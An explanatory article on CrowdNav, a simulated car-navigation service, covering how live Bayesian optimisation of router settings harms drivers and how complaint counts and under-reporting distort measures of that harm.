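# Protecting drivers when a live optimiser tries risky settings: complaints, constraints and safe exploration

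## A live optimiser and the people who use the system

CrowdNav is a simulated car-navigation service that software researchers use to study how a system can tune its own settings while people depend on it. Its routing software, the router, has seven adjustable settings. An optimiser, a program that searches for good values, repeatedly changes those settings while cars are on the road and measures how long the trips take. A configuration is one complete choice of values for the settings, and a trial runs one configuration on the live system long enough to measure its effects. A trial of a bad configuration puts thousands of drivers on slow routes.

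Schmid, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2017) introduced CrowdNav, a hypothetical service inspired by the Waze app, in *Self-Adaptation Based on Big Data Analytics*. Ilias Gerostathopoulos, who had helped to build CrowdNav, later wrote a research seminar abstract, which Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019) collected in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*. He named three open difficulties: finding a good configuration before the traffic changes, keeping the solution stable, and handling drivers' complaints when the optimiser tries risky configurations. The third also arises outside traffic, since any optimiser that experiments on a running service exposes its users to its mistakes.

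### The router and two of its settings

CrowdNav runs on SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that moves each car individually, with a map of the German city of Eichstädt that has about 450 streets and 1,200 intersections. Each car drives to a random destination, picks another on arrival, and carries on indefinitely. Cars that use the service ask the router for a route. The router assigns a cost to every street and then applies Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network. Schmid and colleagues defined the cost of a street as

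$$\text{cost} = w_s(1-F)\,\frac{\text{length}}{\text{maximum speed}} \;+\; w_d\,F\cdot\text{average duration} \;-\; w_b(1-F)\,E .$$

Here $F$ is the freshness of the traffic data on that street. When the data are fresh, the second term dominates and the route depends on other cars' recent travel times. When the data are old, the router falls back on the map. $E$ is 1 for an "explorer", a car that the service deliberately sends down neglected streets to collect traffic data, and 0 for every other car. So the design already inconveniences some drivers to improve navigation overall, even before an optimiser changes any settings.

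Gerostathopoulos, Prehofer and Bures (2018), in *Adapting a System with Noisy Outputs with Statistical Guarantees*, worked with a version of the router that has these seven settings:

| Setting | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Route randomisation | 0 to 0.3 | Random noise in street costs, so that cars do not all get the same route |
| Exploration percentage | 0 to 0.3 | Share of the service's cars that act as explorers |
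| Static information weight | 1 to 2.5 | Importance of street length and speed limit |
| Dynamic information weight | 1 to 2.5 | Importance of observed traffic |
| Exploration weight | 5 to 20 | Degree of exploration by the explorers |
| Data freshness threshold | 100 to 700 | Age beyond which the router discards traffic data |
| Re-routing frequency | 10 to 70 | How often the router recalculates a car's route |

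Route randomisation adds noise to the street costs. At 0.1, it can raise or lower the cost of a street by up to 10%. When many cars leave a residential district for the town centre at the same hour, they may all get the same route and jam it if there is no randomisation. A little noise spreads them over several streets, but a lot sends some of them on pointless detours. In *Automated Online Experiment-Driven Adaptation*, Gerostathopoulos, Plasil and colleagues found in simulation that some randomisation improved routing and more made it worse. The 2018 experiments, in a different traffic situation, ended with a configuration whose route randomisation was 0, a default from earlier trials in other situations. It performed better than another configuration with randomisation near 0.12, but the two also differed in the other six settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation.

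The data freshness threshold also carries risks whether it is set low or high. With a low threshold, the router discards reports quickly and may miss an older jam that still blocks the street, while with a high one it keeps old reports and may steer cars around a jam that has cleared. Which error is worse for drivers depends on how fast the traffic changes and how often cars pass through each street.

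### Why operators experiment on a running service

To compare configurations, CrowdNav records trip overhead, which is the actual trip time divided by the time the trip would take at the speed limit with no traffic. A trip that takes fifteen minutes but would take ten on empty roads has an overhead of 1.5. In practice, overheads range from 1 to about 30.

Nobody can write down how trip overhead depends on the seven settings, because the cars interact and a change that helps one can slow another on the far side of town. Engineers call such a system a black box. They can set the inputs and observe the outputs, but they have no formula linking the two and no derivatives to show which way to adjust the inputs. Black-box optimisation is the search for good inputs under those conditions.

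The output is also noisy. Some trips have a high overhead under any configuration, so a few dozen trips provide little evidence about which configuration is better. The CrowdNav experiments collected 5,000 trip overheads per trial and summarised them by their mean or, in later work, their median. The differences between configurations can be small. In one illustrative comparison from Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, the better configuration lowered mean overhead by 0.024, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gerostathopoulos and auf der Straße point out in *Online Experiment-Driven Learning and Adaptation* that noisy outputs may need monitoring over long periods. Drivers would then spend a long time under each configuration, good or bad.

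A setting's effect can also depend on the situation, meaning the outside conditions during a trial, such as the number of cars on the road. The 2018 experiments tested which settings had a detectable effect on trip overhead in different situations. With 350 cars using the service and no others on the road, the data freshness threshold had the most statistically significant effect. With 400 more cars that did not use the service, it was not in the top three. A configuration that serves drivers well on a quiet morning may therefore be wrong for a busier evening.

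Doing all the tuning in a simulator would spare real drivers from jams, but Schmid and colleagues argued that this would not be enough for a real service because the operating conditions are too uncertain. An accident may block streets, drivers may ignore the routes they receive, and explorers who get very poor routes may stop using the service. That argument is sound, but it does not rule out using a simulator as well, and the 2018 method used one to build up rough knowledge before deployment, which it then corrected with live data. Live experiments have a long precedent in A/B testing, in which companies such as Microsoft and Google show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. However, an A/B test typically compares only a few versions, and seven continuous settings allow far too many combinations for that. Trying only the lowest and highest value of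 each setting takes $2^7 = 128$ configurations, and trying five values of each takes 78,125.

### One cycle of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a search that fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. It suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or resources and only a few can be run. One cycle on CrowdNav runs as follows.

1. The optimiser applies a configuration to the router.
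2. It waits for the change to take effect. In an example from Schmid and colleagues the software ignores the first 1,000 results. Drivers make those trips under the new configuration all the same.
3. It collects 5,000 trip overheads and reduces them to one number.
4. It fits a Gaussian process to the results of every trial so far. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives, for each untried configuration, a predicted value and an uncertainty.
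5. It computes an acquisition function, the score by which it chooses its next trial, and picks the configuration with the highest score.

The cycle repeats for a set number of trials, which was only five in the main 2018 experiment and 20 in a later one.

The Gaussian process rests on an assumption about similarity: configurations with close settings should have close trip overheads. A function called the kernel, written $\Sigma_0(x,x')$, expresses how strongly the results at configurations $x$ and $x'$ should correlate, and it shrinks as they move apart. Let $y$ be the list of overheads from $n$ past trials, $\mu_0$ the overhead expected before any trial, $K$ the table of kernel values between every pair of past trials, and $k(x)$ the list of kernel values between a candidate $x$ and each past trial. If $\lambda^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise, the prediction for $x$ is a normal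 distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu_n(x) = \mu_0 + k(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda^2 I)^{-1}(y-\mu_0),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = \Sigma_0(x,x) - k(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda^2 I)^{-1}k(x).$$

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) derives the noise-free version, with $\lambda = 0$, and the textbook *Bayesian Optimization* (Garnett, 2023) covers exact and noisy observations together. The first formula starts from the prior guess and pulls it toward the results of nearby trials. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the uncertainty that nearby trials have removed. The measured overheads $y$ do not appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel, uncertainty depends on where the past trials were, not on their results.

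The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, and the 2018 CrowdNav experiments used it. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose the search must end after one more trial, and the operator will then keep the best configuration tried. If the lowest overhead so far is $y^*$, a trial at $x$ improves on it by $y^* - f(x)$ when the true overhead $f(x)$ is lower, and by nothing otherwise. The expected improvement is the average of that gain over everything the model considers possible:

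$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(y^*-f(x),\,0)\big] = \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_n(x)}\right) + \sigma_n(x)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_n(x)}\right), \qquad \Delta = y^*-\mu_n(x),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Frazier writes the formula for maximisation, so the signs are reversed here to suit an overhead that should be low. (His printed closed form agrees with this one when $\Delta$ is zero or negative; for positive $\Delta$ its last term should contain $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$.) The derivation assumes noise-free results. A median over 5,000 trips is steady enough to make that a tolerable approximation.

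A small example with invented numbers shows the formula at work. Hold six settings fixed and vary only route randomisation. The baseline configuration, the one in use before the search began, has randomisation 0.10 and a median trip overhead of 1.50. One trial at 0 gave 1.60. Take $\mu_0 = 1.60$, a prior standard deviation of 0.20, no measurement noise, and the kernel $0.04\,e^{-100(x-x')^2}$, under which results at two values 0.10 apart have a correlation of 0.37. The model then gives:

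| Route randomisation | Predicted overhead | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.543 | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| 0.12 | 1.499 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 0.19 | 1.550 | 0.177 | 0.048 |
| 0.30 | 1.598 | 0.200 | 0.040 |

For 0.19 the sum is $-0.050 \times 0.389 + 0.177 \times 0.383 \approx 0.048$, the highest score in the range. The optimiser therefore tries 0.19 next, almost double the baseline value, even though the model predicts that trips will be slower at that setting than they are now.

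### Where the harm comes in

Expected improvement rises with both the predicted quality and the uncertainty $\sigma_n(x)$. In the example, 0.12 has the best prediction but less than half the score of 0.19, because the trial at 0.10 has already removed most of the uncertainty nearby. Exploring untried regions is sensible for a search that has to find the best configuration in a few trials, since they might contain something much better. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues observed this effect on CrowdNav, where Bayesian optimisation occasionally makes big jumps to less visited configurations, some of which may be bad for users.

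According to the model in the example, 0.19 has a 61% chance of producing a worse overhead than the baseline's 1.50, and about a 20% chance of exceeding 1.70. At 0.12, the chance of exceeding 1.70 is far below one in a thousand. A trip that takes ten minutes on empty roads would take fifteen minutes at the baseline overhead and seventeen at 1.70. Over 5,000 such trips, the extra two minutes add up to about 167 hours of driving. This is excess harm, the harm during a trial beyond what the baseline configuration would have caused. A configuration is harmful when it causes more harm to users than a stated limit allows, so whether the extra driving makes 0.19 harmful depends on a limit that someone has to choose.

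None of this enters the score. Because of the $\max(\cdot, 0)$ in the definition, every outcome worse than the current best counts as zero improvement, whether it adds two seconds to a trip or doubles the trip time. That is right in the thought experiment behind the formula, where the operator would discard the bad configuration and keep the old one, but by then drivers have already made the 5,000 trips under the bad configuration.

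The standard problem statement has the same gap. Frazier calls a function expensive to evaluate when the number of evaluations is limited, for reasons such as time, money and the patience of human subjects answering questions. These are all reasons to run few trials, on the assumption that each trial is about as burdensome as the next. That assumption holds well enough for laboratory tests of a material. On a live navigation service, the burden on drivers depends on which configuration is tested, and the optimiser does not have that information before the trial.

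Two features of the method increase drivers' exposure to risky settings. First, the search usually starts with several trials spread over the whole range, often at random, to give the model data to fit. The model has no predictions yet that could protect the drivers in those trials. Second, with seven settings, almost every configuration is far from every past trial. After five or 20 trials, most of the range is about as uncertain as it was at the start, and expected improvement still scores configurations higher for that uncertainty. A bad result raises the predictions for nearby configurations, which steers later trials away from them, but only after drivers have made the trips.

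### Delay, annoyance and physical danger

"Harm" has so far meant longer trips. A navigation service can harm drivers in at least three ways, and a measure of one can be a poor predictor of the others.

Delay is the easiest to measure. Trip overhead captures it directly, although the median over 5,000 trips can be low even when a minority of drivers are badly delayed.

Delay often annoys drivers, but a driver may also resent a strange detour that saved two minutes, or fail to notice a slow route that looked normal. CrowdNav represents annoyance by a complaint, a yes-or-no value that each car using the service reports with its trip overhead. A short rule with a random element generates the complaint from the trip overhead, so delay is the only cause of annoyance in CrowdNav. The complaint rate is the number of complaints divided by the number of completed trips for which a complaint could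 be recorded.

A router could raise the risk of a crash without lengthening anyone's trip, for example by sending heavy traffic past a school or changing a driver's instructions just before a difficult junction. Gerostathopoulos's seminar abstract lists accidents among the results of cars interacting in a city, but CrowdNav's outputs are trip overheads and complaints, neither of which records crashes or near misses.

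Counting collisions in the simulation would not fill the gap. According to SUMO's documentation page *Safety*, the default model of how one car follows another is supposed to keep a minimum distance between them, normally 2.5 metres. SUMO registers a collision when the distance falls below that minimum, in order to detect faults in the model. Alms, in a paper for the SUMO User Conference, explains that SUMO's developers built all its models to avoid collisions under normal traffic conditions. The software should therefore produce no collisions under almost any router configuration, so a trial without collisions is no evidence that real drivers would be equally safe.

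The drivers in CrowdNav are simulated. Their cars have random destinations and no appointments, and a few lines of code generate their complaints. Results from CrowdNav can show how an optimiser trades simulated delay and annoyance against the search for a better configuration. Studies of people are needed to find out how much delay real drivers would tolerate and what they would do when delays exceeded that limit.

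## How the search strategy changes the number of complaints

In *Automated Online Experiment-Driven Adaptation* (2021), Gerostathopoulos and colleagues ran three kinds of search on CrowdNav and counted the complaints during each one. Bayesian optimisation had the lowest complaint rate, although it makes big jumps to untried configurations and might be expected to annoy more drivers than a search that moves in small steps. The comparison was an informal demonstration, and one of its figures is slightly inconsistent. Still, it measured how the search affected users, whereas most earlier work on self-adjusting software had reported only how good the final configuration was and how long the search took.

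### The set-up and the three costs

The researchers put 500 simulated cars on the roads of Eichstädt. Each search could adjust only route randomisation and the data freshness threshold. Each trial again covered 5,000 trips, an average of ten per car, and produced a median trip overhead and a complaint count. Any trip with an overhead above 2.5 had a 50% chance of producing a complaint.

All three searches were designed to lower the median trip overhead. None used complaints to choose its next trial, so the complaint counts are a by-product of a search for faster trips.

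Gerostathopoulos and colleagues distinguish three costs of experimenting on a live system. They treat them as properties of the search strategy.

A search takes longer when it has more trials and a wider range to explore. If an average trip took ten minutes, for example, 500 cars would complete a trial of 5,000 trips in 100 minutes, so 20 trials would take about 33 hours and 63 trials would take 105. In a real city, a search that long would run through several rush hours, so its early and late trials would not be comparable.

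Adaptation cost is what it takes to apply a new configuration. On CrowdNav, it is the wait until every car has picked up the new router settings. It can be much higher elsewhere. For example, a car-sharing company testing different parking locations has to move its cars.

Endurability cost is the dissatisfaction users feel when a configuration makes their trips longer, less comfortable or use more fuel. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues consider it hard to estimate in advance and recommend small preliminary experiments to gauge it. On CrowdNav, they measured it by counting complaints.

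The relative importance of time, expense and user annoyance depends on the application. An ambulance needs its route within seconds, or a minute at most, so time matters most. A website can often apply a new configuration quickly and at little expense, but annoyed users may leave.

### Three ways to search two settings

Grid search fixes its whole list of trials in advance. The researchers chose nine values of route randomisation and seven of the data freshness threshold, and ran all 63 combinations. The search starts at an edge of the range and raises one setting at a time. A bad result does not change the order, so the next trial may well be a neighbouring configuration that is almost as bad. However, the operator gets results spread evenly across the whole range, and can use them to estimate how much each setting matters, alone or in combination with the other.

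Bayesian optimisation followed the cycle described earlier, with a budget of 20 trials.

Local search stays close to a configuration that someone has chosen beforehand. It drew on Evolutionary Operation, the statistician George Box's method of improving an industrial process through small changes, and it works like this:

1. Run the starting configuration, which here had a route randomisation of 0.1 and a data freshness threshold of 400.
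2. Run its four neighbours, which lie one step up or down in one of the two settings.
3. If the best neighbour has a lower median overhead than the current configuration, move there and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

The search may stop at a local optimum, a configuration that performs better than all its neighbours but worse than another further away. The starting point strongly affects how many drivers the search annoys, because the first five trials all test either that point or a configuration one step away.

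The researchers chose these three strategies because they expected each to keep a different cost low: adaptation cost for grid search, time cost for Bayesian optimisation and endurability cost for local search. They warned that Bayesian optimisation might do worse on endurability.

### More trials, more complaints

The last column of the table multiplies the reported number of trials by 5,000.

| Search | Trials | Complaints | Reported complaint rate | Trips |
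|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 63 | 15,405 | 4.89% | 315,000 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 20 | 4,176 | 4.17% | 100,000 |
| Local search | 13 | 3,226 | 4.61% | 65,000 |

Grid search found the best configuration, Bayesian optimisation found one close to it, and local search did less well. A search could have ended early by reaching a median overhead below 1.2, but none did. Grid search and Bayesian optimisation used up their budgets, and local search stopped when it found no better neighbouring configuration.

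Grid search caused 11,229 more complaints than Bayesian optimisation, mostly because it ran more than three times as many trials. At Bayesian optimisation's complaint rate, grid search's 315,000 trips would still have produced about 13,150 complaints. By this calculation, the extra trials account for 80% of the difference and grid search's higher complaint rate accounts for the rest. Applying the grid-search rate to the extra trials instead puts their share at 94%. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues also attribute the difference to the number of trials.

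Grid search also loses its expected advantage on adaptation cost because it runs more trials. The paper defines a search's adaptation cost as the sum of the costs of its individual trials, and on CrowdNav each trial has the same small cost however far the settings move. 63 small moves therefore have over three times the adaptation cost of 20 moves of any size.

The paper reports 13 trials for local search, but 3,226 complaints at a rate of 4.61% imply about 70,000 trips, or 14 trials of 5,000. With 13 trials, the rate would be 4.96%. The algorithm could have produced either number of trials. If it measures every neighbour afresh, one starting trial and three rounds of four neighbours make 13. If it reuses earlier results and moves three steps in a straight line, it needs five trials at first and three after each move, making 14. The number of trials affects the ranking, because at 4.96% local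 search, supposedly the gentlest strategy, would have the highest complaint rate. Bayesian optimisation has the lowest rate in either case.

### Why large jumps need not mean more complaints

Bayesian optimisation jumps between configurations, but it also learns from earlier trials. After a few trials, its model can roughly predict which configurations make trips fast, and the acquisition function assigns some of the remaining trials to those. Only slow trips produce complaints, so a search that tries more fast configurations will tend to cause fewer complaints.

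Grid search tries every combination of values, regardless of earlier results. If its values include both ends of each range, 28 of its 63 configurations have at least one setting at an extreme. Too much randomisation slows trips, and grid search had to try the highest randomisation value with every value of the other setting. Its complaint rate of 4.89% is therefore roughly the average over the whole range, which is what an operator could expect from picking configurations at random. The rate for Bayesian optimisation was about 15% lower.

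Local search avoids extreme settings, but it runs all its trials in one neighbourhood. If the starting configuration is mediocre, most of the configurations near it are too. Small steps limit how much worse than the starting point a trial is likely to be, but they don't guarantee a low complaint rate.

The main concern about big jumps is that a single trial could go very badly for its drivers, and the average complaint rate can't rule that out. Nineteen trials with a complaint rate of 3.75% and one at 12.3% would also give 4,176 complaints. That one trial would exceed the 12% limit at which the 2018 CrowdNav method aborts a trial. The paper reports complaints only for each search as a whole, so we can't tell how bad the worst of the 20 trials was.

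### Total harm and excess harm

Number the trials $t = 1, \dots, T$. Let $n_t$ be the number of trips in trial $t$ and $c_t$ its complaint rate. If complaints are the measure of harm, the total harm of a search is

$$H_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t\,c_t ,$$

which is just the number of complaints during the search. Researchers had used this sum before. Gerostathopoulos, Prehofer and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Aware Stage-Based Experimentation*, defined the cost of one stage of a traffic experiment as the number of complaints received during it, and set a limit on the sum over all stages.

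Total harm is an awkward way to compare searches of different lengths. Some drivers would have complained if nobody had run an experiment, and a longer search collects more of those complaints. Excess harm removes them by subtracting what the baseline configuration would have caused over the same trips. With $c_0$ as the baseline complaint rate in the same traffic,

$$H_{\text{excess}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t\,(c_t - c_0).$$

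The 2021 paper reports no baseline complaint rate, so excess complaints can only be calculated by assuming one. At an illustrative rate of 4%, the baseline would have produced 4,000 complaints over the 100,000 trips of Bayesian optimisation, 176 fewer than the search produced. The excess for grid search would be 15,405 − 12,600 = 2,805, and for local search it would be 626 with 13 trials or 426 with 14. Local search would therefore have caused more than twice as many excess complaints as Bayesian optimisation, despite causing fewer in total.

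The answer is sensitive to the assumption, as two other made-up baselines show:

| Search | Excess at 3% | Excess at 4% | Excess at 4.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 5,955 | 2,805 | 915 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 1,176 | 176 | −424 |
| Local search, 13 trials | 1,276 | 626 | 236 |
| Local search, 14 trials | 1,126 | 426 | 6 |

Bayesian optimisation has less excess harm than local search whenever the baseline complaint rate is above 2.7% (with 13 local-search trials) or 3.2% (with 14). The true baseline was probably higher. The natural baseline is the configuration where local search started. At least five of the local-search trials ran at or next to it, so its complaint rate was probably not far from the local-search average of 4.6% to 5%. If so, drivers as a group may have complained less during the Bayesian search than if the operator had left the router alone. The first local-search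 trial must have produced the actual rate, but the paper does not report it.

The excess can be negative even when some trials were worse than the baseline, because good trials cancel bad ones in the sum. The drivers who got the faster routes may not be the ones who sat in the jams. An operator who cares about that can count only the trials worse than the baseline by replacing $c_t - c_0$ with $\max(c_t - c_0,\, 0)$. This version requires the complaint rate of every trial, so the published totals are not enough.

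Grid search found the best configuration, so the excess harm it caused during the search has to be weighed against the benefit afterwards. At the assumed 4% baseline, it caused 2,629 more excess complaints than Bayesian optimisation. If its configuration then gave a complaint rate 0.1 percentage points lower than the one Bayesian optimisation found, the service would need about 2.6 million later trips to make up the difference, and the configuration would have to remain the better one for all of that traffic.

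### One run of each search

The differences in complaint rate look too large to be due to chance, but treating trips as independent overstates the evidence. Trips in the same trial are related because the cars share the same streets and get stuck in the same jams. If every trip were independent, the gap of 0.71 percentage points between grid search and Bayesian optimisation would be more than nine times its standard error. The number of trials is a better guide to the strength of the evidence, and Bayesian optimisation had 20.

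The course of the search also varies between runs. With different random starting trials, a second run of Bayesian optimisation would visit different configurations and might find a bad one that the first run missed. Local search from another starting point would take a different path. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the complaint rates would vary. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues call the exercise an "informal comparison" meant to demonstrate the three costs.

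The experiment shows that Bayesian optimisation can finish a search on this simulator without a high average complaint rate. The effect of the number of trials should also carry over to other systems, because it is mostly arithmetic. A search with three times as many trips produces more complaints unless its complaint rate is a third as high or lower. The experiment cannot establish a ranking of the strategies by complaint rate, because each was run only once, at one traffic level in one simulated town, with two settings and with complaints generated by a random rule rather than by annoyed drivers.

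In *How do we Evaluate Self-adaptive Software Systems?*, Gerostathopoulos, Vogel and colleagues (2021) surveyed a decade of experiments on software that adjusts itself while it runs. They concluded that analysts need to account for the uncertainties that affect how such a system behaves. In an earlier CrowdNav study, *Planning as Optimization*, Fredericks, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2019) ran each of their search methods 30 times but did not measure complaints. With 500 cars, the best trip overheads averaged 1.624 for random search and 1.630 for Bayesian optimisation, and 30 runs were enough to make that small difference statistically significant.

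No published study seems to have replicated the 2021 complaint counts, although a replication would need few resources. The code is public, and the *CrowdNav* repository includes installation instructions and a link to a guide for running optimisation experiments. Fredericks and colleagues needed about six minutes per trial. At that speed, 30 runs of all three searches would take one machine twelve days. A replication could also measure the baseline complaint rate with one extra trial per run, and list the complaints for every trial to show how bad the worst jumps were.

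## What a driver's complaint measures

The complaints in that comparison came from a four-line function in CrowdNav's code. A trip with an overhead above 2.5 has a 50% chance of producing a complaint, and any other trip has none. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues set that threshold empirically. Real drivers don't follow such a rule, so a complaint count from a real service must be interpreted differently.

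### CrowdNav's rule

Call a trip slow if its overhead is above 2.5, and let $q(x)$ be the share of slow trips under configuration $x$. The expected complaint rate is then

$$c(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q(x) + 0\cdot\big(1-q(x)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q(x).$$

The complaint rates of 4.17% to 4.89% in the 2021 comparison therefore mean roughly 8.3% to 9.8% of trips were slow. At a complaint rate of 12%, the level at which the 2018 method aborts a trial, about 24% of trips are slow. The expected complaint rate can't exceed 50%, even if every trip is slow.

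Once a trip is slow enough to produce a complaint, the rule ignores any further delay. A trip that would take ten minutes on empty roads is as likely to produce a complaint at 26 minutes as at four hours. The rule also depends on overhead, the ratio of actual time to empty-road time, rather than on minutes lost. A two-minute trip that takes six minutes has an overhead of 3 and may produce a complaint over four lost minutes, while a forty-minute trip that takes ninety has an overhead of 2.25 and never produces one, even though the driver lost fifty minutes.

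Inside the simulator, complaints add no information to the trip overheads, because they depend only on those overheads and a random number. Estimating $q$ from complaints is also less precise than counting slow trips directly. Over $n$ independent trips, doubling the complaint rate gives an estimate with variance $q(2-q)/n$, while counting slow trips gives $q(1-q)/n$. When 10% of trips are slow, the first variance is 2.1 times the second, so an operator relying on complaints needs about twice as many trips for the same precision.

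### A better median with more complaints

The optimiser in the 2021 comparison minimised the median trip overhead, but complaints depend on the drivers with the highest overheads. The hypothetical configurations below show how far the median and complaints can diverge over 5,000 trips.

| Configuration | Trip overheads | Median | Mean | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4,600 trips at 1.5, 400 at 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 200 (4%) |
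| A | 4,300 trips at 1.3, 700 at 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.54 | 350 (7%) |
| B | 5,000 trips at 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.40 | 0 |

Under configuration A, most drivers finish a ten-minute trip in 13 minutes instead of 15, but 300 more trips take half an hour. The median and mean trip times both improve, while complaints rise by 75%. A router could produce this pattern by sending more drivers to explore neglected streets, if the traffic data they collected helped everyone else travel faster.

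The 2018 method's final check, which compares the best configuration it found with the baseline, would not catch the problem either. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues take the logarithms of trip overheads before the comparison because the overheads are far from normally distributed, and this reduces the influence of the slowest trips. Configuration A beats the baseline by 5% on the ordinary mean and by 8% on the mean of the logarithms (converted back to an overhead).

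Configuration B has the opposite fault. Every ten-minute trip takes 24 minutes, but nobody complains. A limit on the complaint rate would allow it, while an optimiser that minimised the median would reject it. Minimising the median while limiting complaints therefore covers more cases than either does alone, though a configuration with a good median and many trips as slow as B's would still pass both tests.

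### Why real drivers stay silent

In CrowdNav, each car that uses the service reports yes or no after every trip, so the operator can take a "no" to mean that the driver wasn't annoyed. On a real service, most drivers send nothing. They may have had no harm to report, but they may also have failed to notice it, blamed the wrong system, not known where to report it or not bothered.

Drivers can't easily tell which system to blame because they can't see how long the other route would have taken. A bad route in heavy traffic feels much like heavy traffic. Drivers may also not know where to report a problem, which is a familiar difficulty with traffic signals. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, says callers are often unsure whom to contact in a region where several agencies run the signals. Some agencies put a sticker with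 a phone number on the signal's control cabinet. The manual also suggests a regional website that forwards each complaint to the right agency.

For a group of drivers $g$, let $H_g$ be the number of harmed trips and $r_g$ the probability that a harmed trip leads to a complaint. The expected number of complaints is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_g] = H_g\,r_g, \qquad r_g = p_{\text{notice}}\;p_{\text{blame}}\;p_{\text{know}}\;p_{\text{bother}},$$

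where each probability applies to the drivers who got past the step before it. Modest losses at each step multiply. If 80% notice, half of those blame the navigation service, half of those know where to report and a quarter of those bother, then $r_g$ is 5%. The operator hears about one harmed trip in twenty.

If all drivers were equally likely to report a bad trip, the configuration that caused the most harm would still tend to produce the most complaints, even if the reporting rate were low. Differences in reporting rates between groups are more dangerous because they can reverse that order. Suppose a configuration causes 100 bad trips in an area where drivers report half of them, so the operator receives 50 complaints. The optimiser then tries a configuration that moves the problem to another area, where it causes 200 bad trips but drivers report only a tenth of them, so the operator receives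 20 complaints. Harm has doubled, but complaints have fallen by 60%. The second configuration would produce fewer complaints than the first unless it caused at least 500 bad trips.

People also call about signals for reasons other than bad timing. FHWA's manual lists several, such as an incident near the junction or a caller who doesn't understand how the signal works. For example, drivers resent waiting at a red light when nobody seems to be crossing, without knowing that the signal must allow time for pedestrians. A real complaint count therefore includes the reported part of the harm and some complaints about other things.

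### How duplicate reports reveal who reports

Estimating $r_g$ is difficult because nobody has a list of the harms that went unreported. Two reports from a neighbourhood might mean that residents reported both of its two problems, or only two of twenty. Researchers have often assumed that problems are equally common everywhere, or estimated separately how common they are. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate how likely residents are to report problems from how common the problems are, using the reports alone.

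One study examined the services that residents use to tell a city about fallen trees, potholes and open hydrants. Several people often report the same problem, and cities log the duplicates. The first report shows that the problem exists. After that, the rate of further reports shows how readily people there report problems they encounter.

The method assumes that reports about one problem arrive independently at a steady average rate $\lambda$, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The average delay between the start of the problem and its first report is then $1/\lambda$. For each problem $i$, the researchers start counting just after the first report, at time $s_i$. They stop at $e_i$, when the city inspects or works on the problem or after a fixed maximum period, whichever comes first. If $M_i$ further reports arrive in that window, the simplest estimate of the rate is

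$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}.$$

For example, 20 further reports over a combined 200 days of waiting give a rate $\lambda$ of 0.1 per day and an average delay of ten days. In practice, the researchers fitted a regression in which $\lambda$ depends on the type of problem, its severity and its location.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, and to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. For New York they also removed repeat calls by the same person. The table gives their estimates of the average delay before the first report in two New York boroughs.

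| Problem with a street tree | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People reported hazards much faster than hidden root problems, as one would expect if reporting depends on noticing the problem. But for the same kind of problem, the delay in Queens was about twice as long. Reporting rates differed by up to a factor of three between smaller neighbourhoods. In New York, they were higher in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents. Areas with faster reporting had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems per tree, so the raw counts would have been a poor guide to who reports.

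The delays in the table depend on the model's assumptions. The fitted model puts 66% of problems in a separate class that attracts no further reports in the counting window, and the delays are calculated from the steady reporting rate, leaving that class out. The comparison between boroughs is more reliable, because the coefficients were similar in a version of the model without that class.

Slow reporting matters most when the harm is brief. At the steady rates for hazards, the chance that someone reports a problem within two weeks is above 99% in Manhattan and 96% in Queens. It falls to 60% and 37% within two days, and to 3.1% and 1.6% within 100 minutes, the illustrative length of a CrowdNav trial. Reports about trees don't measure how quickly drivers complain, but the pattern should carry over. A bad trial may end before most of the complaints about it arrive, and the operator may then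 attribute them to the next configuration.

The duplicate method could help with a jam at a particular junction, which many drivers encounter and may report separately. It can't help with a long detour that the router gave to one driver, because nobody else can report that trip. Liu and colleagues restrict the method to public problems with independent witnesses.

### What traffic agencies do with complaints

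Traffic engineers have used complaints to manage a live system for decades. According to FHWA's *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures (ATSPMs)*, a fact sheet from about 2016, the United States had more than 330,000 traffic signals, and complaints were the main measure of performance for the vast majority of them. Agencies typically retimed a signal every three to five years, for about $4,500 per junction, and relied on the public to report problems in between.

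FHWA's manual describes what should happen after a call. The agency records the place, the time of day and the caller's description. An engineer visits at the same time of day, inspects the equipment and compares the traffic with earlier counts. The engineer may change the split (the division of green time between directions) or the offset (when the green starts relative to neighbouring signals), and then watches the junction to check the effect. The agency tells the caller what it did, ideally within a week of the call.

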